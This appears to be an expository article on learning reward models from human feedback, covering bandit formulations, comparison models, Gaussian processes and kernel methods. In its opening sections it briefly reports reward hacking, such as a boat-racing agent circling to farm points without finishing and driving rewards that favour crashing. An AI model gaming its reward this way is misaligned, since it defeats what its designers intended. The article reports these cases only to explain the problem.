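# Learning reward models from human feedback on selected policies, treated as a bandit and Gaussian process problem

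## How reward learning moves the work from writing rewards to choosing queries

Reward learning gives a machine a goal without requiring anyone to write the goal as a formula. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error against a numerical score. A reward function sets this score by rating how good each behaviour is. The program's rule for acting is its policy. A policy generally assigns a probability to each possible action in every situation, but in the simplest case it is a single action or response. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, whether or not the reward function matches what its author intended.

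In reward learning, the true reward function exists only in a person's head. The designer shows people how some policies behave, collects their judgements, and fits a reward model (an estimate of the reward function) to the answers. A training algorithm then optimises a policy against that model. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the method is attractive because people can refine behaviour through feedback instead of stating a reward function in advance. Bhatia, Guo and Steinhardt go further in *Reward Learning as Doubly Nonparametric Bandits* (2023), saying that the method shifts the burden of specification to designing the queries, which means choosing which behaviour to show. Taken literally, this implies that a designer who picks good queries has little else to specify.

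### Where hand-written rewards fail

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them closely. For nine of the ten, they could calculate the total reward for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination and for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashes the higher total.

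The two that passed this test failed a finer one. Write $G$ for the total reward of a drive and look for the success probability $p$ at which setting off is worth exactly as much as staying put:

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{arrive}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

The value of $p$ converts into kilometres per collision, which makes it comparable with human accident records. None of the nine reward functions demanded safer driving than that of a drunk American aged 16 or 17. The strictest would have approved a policy that crashes about 2,000 times as often as such a driver. (One of the nine came from a racing game, where real-world standards hardly apply.)

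A driving reward is hard to write because it has to put progress, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear and passenger comfort on one scale, and few people can say how many metres of progress would offset a collision. So designers tune the reward by trial and error until the trained program drives acceptably, as all eight research groups that described their process to Knox and colleagues had done. This method catches only the mistakes that show up in training.

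A program that optimises well will find mistakes in its reward function. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a boat-racing game in which the score came from hitting targets along the course. The trained program found a lagoon where it could circle forever, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and rammed other boats, yet it scored on average 20 percent more than human players without finishing the race. Any spectator could have pointed out the problem. Reward learning makes use of the fact that people can often judge behaviour easily even when it is hard to write a reward function for it.

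### The loop, step by step

The loop starts with choosing query policies, the policies whose behaviour people will see. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) presents a system for video games and simulated robots that uses its current policy as the query policy. The software cuts clips of one to two seconds from recordings of that policy acting.

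A person then watches two clips side by side and says which is better, or declares a tie. If they say they cannot compare the two, the pair is excluded from the data. Some designers instead ask for a numerical score of a single behaviour.

Next comes the fitting. To learn from comparisons, the designer needs an assumption about how rewards turn into answers, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It makes the probability of preferring behaviour $A$ to behaviour $B$ a logistic function of the difference in reward:

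$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Two behaviours with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the better behaviour a 73 percent chance of being preferred, and a difference of 3 gives it a 95 percent chance. The reward model is fitted to make the recorded answers as probable as possible.

Finally, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm optimises the policy against the reward model. The improved policy behaves differently, so it yields new clips, and the cycle repeats. In Christiano and colleagues' system, these steps run in parallel, so the policy keeps training while answers come in and the reward model changes.

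Active reward learning with a probabilistic reward model goes back to robotics. In *Active Reward Learning*, Daniel, Viering and colleagues (2014) taught a five-fingered robot hand to grasp a box by having an expert rate some of its attempts between −1,000 and 1,000. They modelled the ratings with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that gives an uncertainty for each prediction, and their program requested a rating only when that uncertainty was large. Three trials took 6, 12 and 27 ratings, the last after a thumb joint had broken and the robot had to find another grip. A simple hand-coded reward based on the same fingertip forces as the learned reward lifted the box but did not keep it in its original orientation. Daniel and colleagues also argued, nine years before Bhatia and colleagues made their own burden-shift argument, that hand-coded rewards had merely replaced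 the problem of writing a controller with the problem of writing a reward.

Christiano and colleagues brought the idea to deep neural networks. They used 900 comparisons, gathered in under an hour, to train a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, and it is unclear how anyone would write a reward for that by hand. Daniel and colleagues had preferred to ask for scores, because a comparison conveys a single bit and cannot express a strong preference. Christiano and colleagues asked for comparisons instead, and found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores. Reward models fitted to comparisons also worked much better than models fitted to scores on the simulated robots, though neither was consistently better on the video games. A program supplied the answers in that test, so the results are evidence about fitting reward models but not about how well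 people give scores.

### The loop as a bandit problem

Without the videos and the neural networks, what remains is a bandit problem, so called after the slot machine. A learner repeatedly picks an option and learns only about the option it picked. In round $t$ it picks $x_t$ and receives

$$y_t = f(x_t) + \varepsilon_t$$

where $f$ is the unknown reward and $\varepsilon_t$ is noise. In Bhatia and colleagues' version the options are policies, and each reply is a noisy score of a whole policy.

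There are two standard ways to count what the learner loses. Excess risk, or simple regret, looks only at the policy the learner settles on at the end. Let $F(\pi, r)$ be the reward that policy $\pi$ earns under reward function $r$, let $r^*$ be the true reward function and $\pi^*$ the best policy under it. The excess risk of the final policy $\hat\pi$ is

$$\Delta(\hat\pi) = F(\pi^*, r^*) - F(\hat\pi, r^*)$$

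Cumulative regret adds up the losses over everything the learner tried along the way, with $x^*$ as the best option:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[f(x^*) - f(x_t)\bigr]$$

A simulated crash may be the most informative thing to show someone. Showing it adds nothing to excess risk but counts in full toward cumulative regret. Excess risk is the natural measure for training in a simulator, while cumulative regret suits a system that learns while it serves people.

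The learner's other choice is when to decide on its queries. In passive querying it fixes the whole set $Q = \{\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n\}$ before the first answer arrives. In active querying each choice may depend on all earlier answers:

$$\pi_{t+1} = g(\pi_1, y_1, \dots, \pi_t, y_t)$$

Bıyık (2022) points out in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that a comparison carries much less information than a full demonstration of the task. A robot that learns from comparisons should therefore choose them carefully, which is the case for active querying.

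Christiano and colleagues found mixed evidence on how much the choice of queries matters. Their system picked the pairs of clips on which several reward models disagreed most, and on some tasks this did worse than picking pairs at random. Yet collecting all the comparisons at the start of training gave poor results. In Pong, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and played very long rallies. The early clips came from a policy that could barely play, so people's answers gave the reward model little information about good play. Which policies people saw seems to have mattered more here than how the software paired their clips, which fits fairly well with the claim that reward learning moves the work to choosing queries.

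### A weight that no answer reveals

A small example shows how much can hang on the queries. Suppose a driver's true reward depends on speed $s$ and on distance $d$ to other cars, in convenient units:

$$r = w_s s + w_d d, \qquad w_s = 1,\; w_d = 2$$

The designer knows this form but not the weights, and happens to show only pairs of drives in which both cars keep the same distance. Then $d_A = d_B$, and

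$$r(A) - r(B) = w_s(s_A - s_B) + w_d(d_A - d_B) = w_s(s_A - s_B)$$

The second weight, $w_d$, cancels out of the difference and so does not affect the Bradley–Terry probability. Shown speeds of 3 and 2, the driver picks the faster car 73 percent of the time, and would do the same if $w_d$ were 0 or −5. A million such answers would give a precise estimate of $w_s$ but leave $w_d$ undetermined. A fitting method that penalises large weights will set $w_d$ to zero, and a Bayesian method will return its prior for $w_d$ unless that prior makes the two weights dependent.

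One policy tailgates at speed 3 and distance 1, for a true reward of 5. Another drives at speed 2 and distance 3, for a true reward of 8. The reward model with $w_d = 0$ scores them 3 and 2, so optimising against it selects the tailgating policy. The excess risk is 3 whether the model is trained on ten answers or ten million.

A different pair removes the problem. If the driver chooses between speed 3 at distance 1 and speed 2 at distance 2, the true reward difference is −1, so the driver picks the faster car only 27 percent of the time. Because $w_s$ is already known, that frequency determines $w_d$. Bhatia and colleagues prove more generally that queries at right angles to the directions that matter for the reward leave a constant excess risk.

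The fault lies in the choice of pairs, not in the use of comparisons. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), drawing on proofs in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), considers a person who follows the Bradley–Terry model, sees everything relevant and compares every possible pair of behaviours. Those answers determine the total reward of each behaviour up to one shared constant, and therefore the best policy. Under these assumptions, Bhatia and colleagues are almost exactly right, because the designer only has to choose the queries and collect enough answers.

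Much depends on the assumptions, though. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) restates the general point that more than one reward function usually explains the same feedback. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives a case where this does harm. Adding a small bonus to every time step does not change comparisons between equally long clips. But if the task ends when the robot reaches its goal, the bonus rewards it for taking longer, which can change the best policy.

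### Treating a written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating the reward function a designer has already written as evidence about the true one. In the paper's example, an engineer writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, and tests it on those terrains. The robot later encounters lava. The reward function has no sensible value for lava, so a robot that optimizes it literally may drive into the lava.

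Inverse reward design starts from the assumption that the engineer probably wrote something that works where she tested it. With $\tilde w$ for the weights she wrote, $w^*$ for the true weights and $\tilde M$ for the test environment,

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\bigl(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\,w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\,]\bigr)$$

where $\phi(\xi)$ lists the features of a behaviour $\xi$, the average runs over the behaviour that $\tilde w$ produces in $\tilde M$, and $\beta$ expresses how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a distribution over the true weights. Since $\tilde M$ contains no lava, the weight on lava has no effect on the formula, and the robot ends up as uncertain about lava as it began.

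This is the same situation as the unseen distance weight, except that the robot tracks what it doesn't know and, with a risk-averse planner, goes around the lava. The environments in which the designer tests her reward now serve as queries, and she has to choose them. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) uses this by letting designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and then combining the rewards as separate observations.

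A preference missing from a reward function can go unnoticed for a long time if the program behaves well in testing. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a shopper who tunes a flight-booking program until it picks the right ticket, a nonstop flight for 7 dollars. She dislikes overnight flights but forgets to specify this because the program never wrongly picked one. The next time she uses it, it books an overnight flight. The paper proposes having her choose between candidate reward functions that lead to two worse tickets, an overnight one for 6 dollars and a daytime one for 8, so that her choice reveals the missing preference. In simulations where a program answered in the shopper's place, this method often fully recovered the true reward function.

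### What the designer still has to specify

Bhatia and colleagues' framework takes as given the set of possible reward functions, the set of available policies, and the mapping between the two. In applied work, somebody has to supply these, along with a few items that the mathematics doesn't include.

Basu, Singhal and Dragan (2018), in *Learning from Richer Human Guidance*, taught a simulated car people's preferred driving style. They built a pool of 7,000 queries from 40 traffic situations and 19 "plausible" reward functions, after screening out reward functions that encourage crashing. The screening was sensible, but it meant that the researchers had built the judgement that crashes are bad into the candidate behaviours by hand, before anyone answered a question.

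Choosing features is a larger task. Basu and colleagues' reward was a weighted sum of seven features, including speed, distance to other cars and position in the lane. Daniel and colleagues assumed that good features were available. *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features* (2021) suggests that a similar hand-coded list for driving may not fully capture a driver's reward, and trains a neural network to add another feature. A missing feature is a worse problem than the unseen weight in the driving example, because better queries cannot fix it. Choosing a kernel, a function that specifies how strongly the rewards of two options should resemble each other, is another form of the same decision. Whatever the representation, people can only judge what they can see, so Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty on large motor torques from their robot tasks because torques are not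 visible on video.

In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) try to shift some of this work to the robot. People attend to only a few aspects of a task at once, so the robot targets its comparisons at the features that earlier teaching left unclear and tells the person what to look at. In simulation, the targeted queries outperformed standard active querying by up to 30.8 percent when there were few queries. The robot still needs a set of features to target.

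The designer also has to specify a model of how people answer. Christiano and colleagues modified the Bradley–Terry model by assuming that people answer at random 10 percent of the time, since people can make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. Basu and colleagues used a small pilot study to estimate reliability as a factor that multiplies the reward difference. The factor was 1.6 for plain comparisons and 5.65 when the program also asked which feature had decided the answer. For a reward difference of 1, these factors correspond to 83 percent and over 99 percent correct answers. Basu and colleagues acknowledge that the second set of pairs may have been easier. If so, reliability depends on the queries, and a designer has to consider the two together.

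Designers must also choose who answers the queries and what instructions they receive. Most of the people who answered in Christiano and colleagues' experiments were contractors given a one- or two-sentence description of each task; for the backflip, the researchers answered the queries themselves. On one walking task, human answers worked better than simulated ones, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that was "standing upright". That instruction specified a small part of the reward in English. For a real car, choosing who answers is a political question, since passengers, pedestrians and regulators all have a stake in how it drives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats the choice of annotators as part of the query design because they differ in reliability. This approach deals with careless annotators but doesn't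 determine whose preferences should count.

So queries replace hand-set weights only for the part of the reward that lies within a representation someone has already chosen. The designer still chooses the representation, the person who gives feedback and the model of that person, and some of these choices are also ways of specifying the reward.

Choosing queries also means deciding when to stop asking for feedback. Daniel and colleagues' program requested a rating only when its uncertainty exceeded the estimated noise in the expert's ratings by a set factor. On a simulated reaching task, raising that factor from 1.3 to 1.5 halved the number of ratings and moderately reduced performance, but raising it much further made learning fail. Christiano and colleagues concluded from their costs that reducing the number of human answers further would soon bring little benefit. Five thousand comparisons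 took about five hours, or 36 dollars at the American minimum wage, and the computing for the same training run cost 25 dollars.

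## Estimating a reward from scores and comparisons with a Gaussian process

Daniel and colleagues modeled the reward with a Gaussian process, which gives an error bar with every prediction. Their program used these error bars to determine when to stop requesting ratings. With numerical scores, a short formula gives both the prediction and the error bar. Comparisons are harder to use because a choice between two drives shows only which one has the higher reward, not the value of either reward.

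### Kernels and Gaussian processes

Take two driving styles, A and B, that nobody has judged yet, and treat their unknown rewards $f(A)$ and $f(B)$ as random. Let each have mean 0 and variance 1, and let their covariance be 0.5. The positive covariance means that the two rewards tend to be high or low together, so good news about A is also mild good news about B. For choosing between them, only the difference matters, and its variance is

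$$\mathrm{Var}[f(A)-f(B)] = 1 + 1 - 2(0.5) = 1$$

A Gaussian process extends this to any number of options. As Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, define it, the rewards of any finite list of options follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A mean function $m(x)$ gives the expected reward of each option, and a kernel $k(x,x')$ gives the covariance for each pair. Not every formula can serve as a kernel. For all options $x_i$ and weights $c_i$ it has to satisfy

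$$\sum_i\sum_j c_i c_j\, k(x_i,x_j) \ge 0$$

because the left side is the variance of the weighted sum $\sum_i c_i f(x_i)$, and a variance cannot be negative. The options themselves need not be lists of numbers. There are kernels for text strings, graphs and molecules.

Two kernels recur throughout the theory. The squared exponential kernel is

$$k(x,x') = \exp\!\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{\gamma^2}\right)$$

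where the bandwidth $\gamma$ sets how far apart two options must be before their rewards become nearly unrelated. Functions drawn from a Gaussian process with this kernel are infinitely differentiable. The Matérn kernels have an extra parameter $\nu$ for smoothness. At $\nu = 1/2$ the kernel is $\exp(-\|x-x'\|/h)$, with bandwidth $h$, and the functions are jagged. As $\nu$ grows they become smoother, and in the limit the Matérn kernel turns into the squared exponential.

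The two kernels treat nearby options differently. With both bandwidths set to 1, the standard deviation of the reward difference between two options at distance 0.1 is 0.14 under the squared exponential kernel and 0.44 under the Matérn kernel with $\nu = 1/2$. At distance 0.01, these fall to 0.014 and 0.14. For example, one car might pass a cyclist with a centimetre to spare while another clips the cyclist. If the kernel measures distance by the cars' paths, a squared exponential kernel with a wide bandwidth implies that these two drives almost certainly have nearly the same reward. A designer who chooses this kernel is therefore making an assumption about people's values, probably without realizing it.

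### The functions a kernel can express

Much of the theory treats the reward as fixed but unknown, not as random. It then needs a set of candidate functions, and the kernel supplies one: the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. Its members are weighted sums of kernels centred on particular options, together with the limits of such sums:

$$f(x) = \sum_i c_i\, k(x, x_i), \qquad \|f\|^2 = \sum_i\sum_j c_i c_j\, k(x_i,x_j)$$

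The norm $\|f\|$ measures how complex a function is, relative to the kernel. For the two driving styles, a function that equals 1 at both A and B has a squared norm of 1.33. A function that equals 1 at A and −1 at B has a squared norm of 4, because it gives opposite values to two options that are similar under the kernel.

The two approaches use the same kernel but make slightly different assumptions. If the RKHS has infinitely many dimensions, a function drawn from the Gaussian process lies outside it with probability one. For a Matérn kernel on $d$ features, Kanagawa and colleagues show that a drawn function has smoothness of essentially $\nu$, while the RKHS has smoothness $\nu + d/2$. With two features, the difference is one derivative. A theorem about rewards with a bounded RKHS norm therefore covers smoother rewards than a designer may have in mind when choosing a Gaussian process with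 the same kernel.

### Learning from scores

Suppose people have scored options $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and each score $y_i$ equals the reward plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between the scored options, $\mathbf{k}(x)$ the vector of kernel values between them and a new option $x$, and $\mathbf{y}$ the vector of scores. With a prior mean of zero, the rewards given the scores again form a Gaussian process, with mean and variance

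$$\bar m(x) = \mathbf{k}(x)^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y}$$

$$\bar v(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^\top (K+\sigma^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x)$$

For a single score, these matrices are plain numbers. Suppose the noise variance is 0.5 and a passenger gives style A a score of 1. The mean for A becomes $1/1.5 = 0.67$ and its variance drops from 1 to 0.33. Nobody has scored B, but its mean rises to $0.5/1.5 = 0.33$ and its variance drops to 0.83. The variance of the difference between A and B also drops to 0.83.

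The scores $\mathbf{y}$ do not appear in the variance formula. If the kernel and noise level are fixed, a designer needs to know only which options people will score to compute the variance of every prediction before collecting any scores.

Kernel ridge regression arrives at the same predictions without any probability. It looks for the function in the RKHS that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \bigl(f(x_i)-y_i\bigr)^2 + \lambda\|f\|^2$$

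which trades off fit to the scores against complexity. To see why the answer is the same, take the logarithm of the Gaussian process posterior for the rewards $\mathbf{f}$ of the scored options. Apart from a constant, it is

$$-\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^n (f(x_i)-y_i)^2 - \frac12\,\mathbf{f}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{f}$$

The term $\mathbf{f}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{f}$ is the smallest squared RKHS norm of any function that takes the values $\mathbf{f}$. Maximising the whole expression is therefore the same as minimising the ridge objective with $\lambda = \sigma^2/n$. Because a Gaussian distribution peaks at its mean, the most probable function is also the posterior mean.

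The error bar also has a meaning without probability, so someone who rejects the idea of a random reward can still use it. Kanagawa and colleagues show that, at an option nobody has scored, $\sqrt{\bar v(x)+\sigma^2}$ equals the worst error that kernel ridge regression can make in predicting a new score there, over all combinations of reward function and noise whose joint norm is at most 1.

Assuming the wrong smoothness for the reward requires more data, and how much more depends on whether the assumed smoothness is too high or too low. Kanagawa and colleagues restate a theorem for scores of randomly drawn options, in which the guaranteed squared error shrinks like $n^{-2\min(\alpha,\beta)/(2\alpha+d)}$, where $n$ is the number of scores, $d$ is the number of features, $\beta$ is the true smoothness and $\alpha$ is the smoothness of the Gaussian process. With two features and a true smoothness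 of 2, cutting the guaranteed error tenfold takes about 32 times as many scores if the kernel matches, 46 times as many if the designer assumes a smoothness of 1.5, and 316 times as many if the designer assumes 4. A rougher kernel therefore seems safer when the true smoothness is uncertain.

### From scores to comparisons

A model of comparisons has to say how a person turns two rewards into one choice. Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, suppose that Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ disturbs the perceived reward of each option and that the person picks whichever then looks better. The two noises add up, so the probability of preferring A is

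$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{f(A)-f(B)}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Statisticians call this the probit model. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution instead, as Menn, Stenger and Trimpe (2026) note in *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback*, the result is the logistic curve of the Bradley–Terry model. After rescaling, the two curves are so alike that the choice is mostly one of mathematical convenience.

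The formula for scores doesn't work with either. With scores, Bayes' rule multiplies two bell curves, which gives another bell curve. With a comparison, it multiplies a bell curve by an S-shaped curve. If A wins, this greatly reduces the density at large negative values of $f(A)-f(B)$ but leaves it almost unchanged at large positive ones, so the resulting distribution is skewed and no longer Gaussian.

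Chu and Ghahramani's remedy is the Laplace approximation, which replaces the skewed distribution by a Gaussian with the same peak and the same curvature at the peak. To find the peak, the program minimises

$$S(\mathbf{f}) = -\sum_{j}\ln\Phi(z_j) + \frac12\,\mathbf{f}^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{f}$$

where $z_j$ is the reward difference between winner and loser in comparison $j$, divided by $\sqrt2\,\sigma$. The function $S$ is convex, so a standard method such as Newton's cannot get stuck at a false minimum. If $\Lambda$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the first term at the minimum, the approximate covariance is $(K^{-1}+\Lambda)^{-1}$. The predicted probability that option $a$ beats option $b$ then becomes

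$$P(a\succ b) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{2\sigma^2+v_{ab}}}\right)$$

where $\mu_a$ and $\mu_b$ are the predicted rewards and $v_{ab}$ is the variance of their difference. Uncertainty about the rewards pulls the prediction towards 50 percent, just as noise in the answers does.

The computation grows with the cube of the number of distinct options, not the number of comparisons, which helps when people compare the same few options repeatedly. The same approximation also estimates how probable the answers are under a given kernel and noise level, and Chu and Ghahramani use this estimate to tune both.

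If A wins one comparison in the example, again with a noise variance of 0.5 per option, the Laplace approximation gives the difference $f(A)-f(B)$ a mean of 0.51 and a variance of 0.66. The exact posterior has mean 0.56 and variance 0.68, so the approximation is slightly too low on both. Another method, expectation propagation, fits a Gaussian to each answer's contribution in turn and repeats until the fits stop changing. Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues (2020), in *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, describe it as more accurate but slower, and chose the Laplace approximation for their robots because of its speed. Menn and colleagues still use the Laplace approximation.

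### Updating after each answer

When the program chooses each query from the latest estimate, refitting the whole model after every answer takes a lot of computation. *Fully sequential Gaussian process regression for preference learning* (Ryzhov, 2026) presents a method that avoids refitting. After each comparison, the method computes the exact mean and covariance of the skewed posterior, replaces that posterior with the Gaussian process that has the same mean and covariance, and uses it as the prior for the next answer. TrueSkill, a system for rating players of online games, works in a similar way.

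Write $w$ for the winner, $l$ for the loser and $\tau^2$ for the noise variance of the comparison, which equals $2\sigma^2$ in the notation above. The update needs three quantities:

$$c(x) = k(x,w)-k(x,l)$$

$$r^2 = k(w,w)+k(l,l)-2k(w,l)+\tau^2$$

$$u = \frac{m(w)-m(l)}{r}$$

The first is the covariance between the reward of option $x$ and the reward difference in the pair, the second is the total variance of the noisy difference, and $u$ measures how strongly the model expected this winner. With $g = \phi(u)/\Phi(u)$, where $\phi$ is the standard Gaussian density, the new mean and kernel are

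$$m'(x) = m(x) + \frac{g}{r}\,c(x)$$

$$k'(x,x') = k(x,x') - \frac{g(u+g)}{r^2}\,c(x)\,c(x')$$

This update takes about as much computation as an update from a score. Surprising answers change the estimate more than expected ones. A surprising answer with $u=-1$ moves the mean about five times as far as an expected one with $u=1$, and removes more than twice as much variance. The error bars therefore depend on what people answer, unlike with scores.

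For the two driving styles, $c(A)=0.5$, $c(B)=-0.5$, $r^2=2$ and $u=0$, which gives $g=0.80$. If A wins, its mean rises to 0.28 and B's falls to −0.28. The comparison also changes predictions for styles that nobody has seen. For example, the mean of a third style whose covariance is 0.8 with A and 0.4 with B rises by 0.23.

| Answers received | Variance of $f(A)$ | Variance of $f(B)$ | Variance of $f(A)-f(B)$ |
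|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One score of A | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| One comparison of A and B | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| One score of A and one of B | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.50 |

For picking the better style, one comparison is more useful than one score. It gives 64 percent of the variance reduction that scoring both styles would, but almost no information about how good either style is.

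The update is exact in mean and covariance only for the first answer. Each later update starts from an approximation, so errors could accumulate. After one step the error is tiny, with the model giving a 66.8 percent chance that A wins a second time when the exact figure is two thirds. Over many steps, Ryzhov finds that comparing distant options can cause drift and that comparing close ones counteracts it. The proposed algorithm therefore sometimes replaces its chosen pair with another pair on the line between the two options.

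Ryzhov uses this device to prove that the estimates lead to the best option in the long run. For a Matérn kernel with $\nu = 3d/2$, the guaranteed excess risk shrinks roughly like $n^{-1/4}$ with $n$ comparisons, and like $n^{-3/8}$ with $n$ scores under the best known methods. Halving the guaranteed risk therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons but only about six times as many scores. It is not known whether a better analysis or algorithm could narrow this gap.

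### Turning rewards into differences

There is another way to organise the calculation, which works with reward differences from the start. Define $h(x,x') = f(x)-f(x')$ and ask how the differences in two pairs, $(a,b)$ and $(a',b')$, vary together. Covariance is linear in each argument, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}\bigl[f(a)-f(b),\; f(a')-f(b')\bigr] = k(a,a')-k(a,b')-k(b,a')+k(b,b')$$

The right-hand side is the dueling kernel, a kernel on pairs. It reduces learning a reward from comparisons to learning a single function $h$ from yes-or-no labels. The covariance of the pair (A, B) with itself is $1+1-0.5-0.5=1$, the prior variance of the difference between their rewards. Swapping the order within one pair flips the sign of the covariance because it flips the sign of that pair's difference. A pair made of the same option twice has zero covariance with every pair.

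Kayal, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Optimization from Human Feedback*, combine this kernel with the Bradley–Terry model. If the winner comes first in each recorded pair $z_i$, their estimate is the function that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\!\bigl(1+e^{-h(z_i)}\bigr) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\|h\|^2$$

This is logistic regression with a penalty on complexity, and the solution is a weighted sum of dueling kernels centred on the pairs people have compared. With $\lambda=1$, one win for A gives an estimated difference of 0.40. This is lower than the probit model's 0.51 because the standard logistic curve corresponds to noisier judgments, with a noise variance of about 3.3 instead of 1.

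A penalised estimate has no posterior, so its error bar has to come from elsewhere. Let $\mathbb{k}$ be the dueling kernel, $\mathbb{K}$ its matrix over the recorded pairs, and $\mathbb{k}_n(z)$ the vector of its values between those pairs and a new pair $z$. Kayal and colleagues adapt the formula for scores:

$$s^2(z) = \mathbb{k}(z,z) - \mathbb{k}_n(z)^\top(\mathbb{K}+\lambda\kappa I)^{-1}\,\mathbb{k}_n(z)$$

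The constant $\kappa$ is the inverse of the logistic curve's slope at the largest possible difference in reward between two options. For a pair of equally good options the inverse slope is 4, and with $\kappa=4$ a single answer would lower the variance in the example from 1 to 0.80. But if rewards can range from −5 to 5, $\kappa$ exceeds 22,000 and the same answer lowers the variance only to 0.99995. The formula stays valid because it treats every answer as if it came from the least informative pair. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (2026) instead weights each past comparison by the slope at its own estimated difference. This weight is 1/4 when the estimated rewards are equal and falls toward 0 as the difference between them grows. With this weighting, the variance in the example drops to 0.81.

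A function of the form $f(x)-f(x')$ cannot represent circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* generalises Chu and Ghahramani's model so that the learned preferences need not fit any ranking. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) also covers people who cannot tell similar options apart and people who weigh several conflicting goals. However, optimising a policy requires a single number to maximise, which circular preferences do not provide.

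### What comparisons leave open

Answers to comparisons depend only on differences in reward, so they cannot determine a constant added to every reward. In the example, the variance of the sum $f(A)+f(B)$ is exactly 3 both before and after the comparison. Bıyık and colleagues remove the ambiguity by setting the reward of one arbitrary option to zero, and argue that this adds no assumption.

That is true of what the model can represent, but not quite of its prior. Their kernel comes from conditioning a Gaussian process to be zero at the chosen option. Setting B to zero this way reduces the prior variance of the difference from 1 to 0.75, so the model starts with a smaller expected gap between the two styles. The dueling kernel avoids this side effect.

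Comparisons also don't determine the scale of the reward unless the designer knows how noisy the answers are, because doubling both the rewards and the standard deviation of the noise leaves every choice probability unchanged.

A comparison also conveys at most one bit of information, and it conveys that much only if both answers were equally likely and the person makes no mistakes. Even with perfect answers, finding the best of 1,000 equally promising options takes at least ten comparisons, because nine answers can distinguish only 512 cases. In the example, the comparison yields just 0.28 bits about the reward difference, because the uncertainty in the answer comes mostly from noise. Scoring both styles would yield 0.5 bits. As the noise shrinks, the information from scores grows without limit, while a comparison still yields no more than one bit. This is why so much work goes into choosing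 queries by their expected information gain.

Some designers ask for a more informative answer instead. In *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (Rajagopalan, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), a user steers an image generator towards a picture in their mind by choosing the closest of several candidates. Choosing among four images gives at most two bits of information, compared with one bit for choosing between two, but each question takes somewhat more effort, and the system is limited to about 50 questions.

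Menn and colleagues let people flag a robot trial as a crash, and their program records that trial as worse than every successful trial so far. One flag after ten successes adds ten comparisons to the data. On synthetic test functions, this method reduced crashes by 63 percent.

### Uncertainty in neural reward models

Large reward models are neural networks, for which the exact calculations above are impractical. An ordinary network predicts a single number for each option, with no estimate of its uncertainty. The usual substitute is to train several reward models on the same answers, with different random starting weights and often different resamples of the data, and use the spread of their predictions as the uncertainty. Christiano and colleagues' system measured disagreement this way.

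When the feedback is comparisons, the relevant spread is in the reward difference between two options. Suppose three models give A and B the rewards (5, 4), (1, 0) and (−2, −3). Their rewards for A range from −2 to 5, but in all three A is ahead of B by 1. A program that queried options with a large spread in reward would use comparisons to try to learn a constant added to every reward, which comparisons can't reveal.

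With Gaussian scores there is a recipe that makes an ensemble match the Gaussian process exactly. For each member, draw a reward function from the prior, add fresh noise to the recorded scores, and use the posterior mean formula to correct the drawn function towards them. In the example, if $a$ is the drawn reward of A and $e$ the fresh noise, the member's estimate is

$$a + \frac{1}{1.5}\,(1+e-a) = \frac23 + \frac{a}{3} + \frac{2e}{3}$$

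Over many members, this has mean 0.67 and variance $\frac19+\frac49(0.5)=0.33$, the same as the exact posterior. In a deep network, random initial weights replace the drawn function, and resampled data replaces the fresh noise. This analogy is loose, and no theorem guarantees that the spread is correct.

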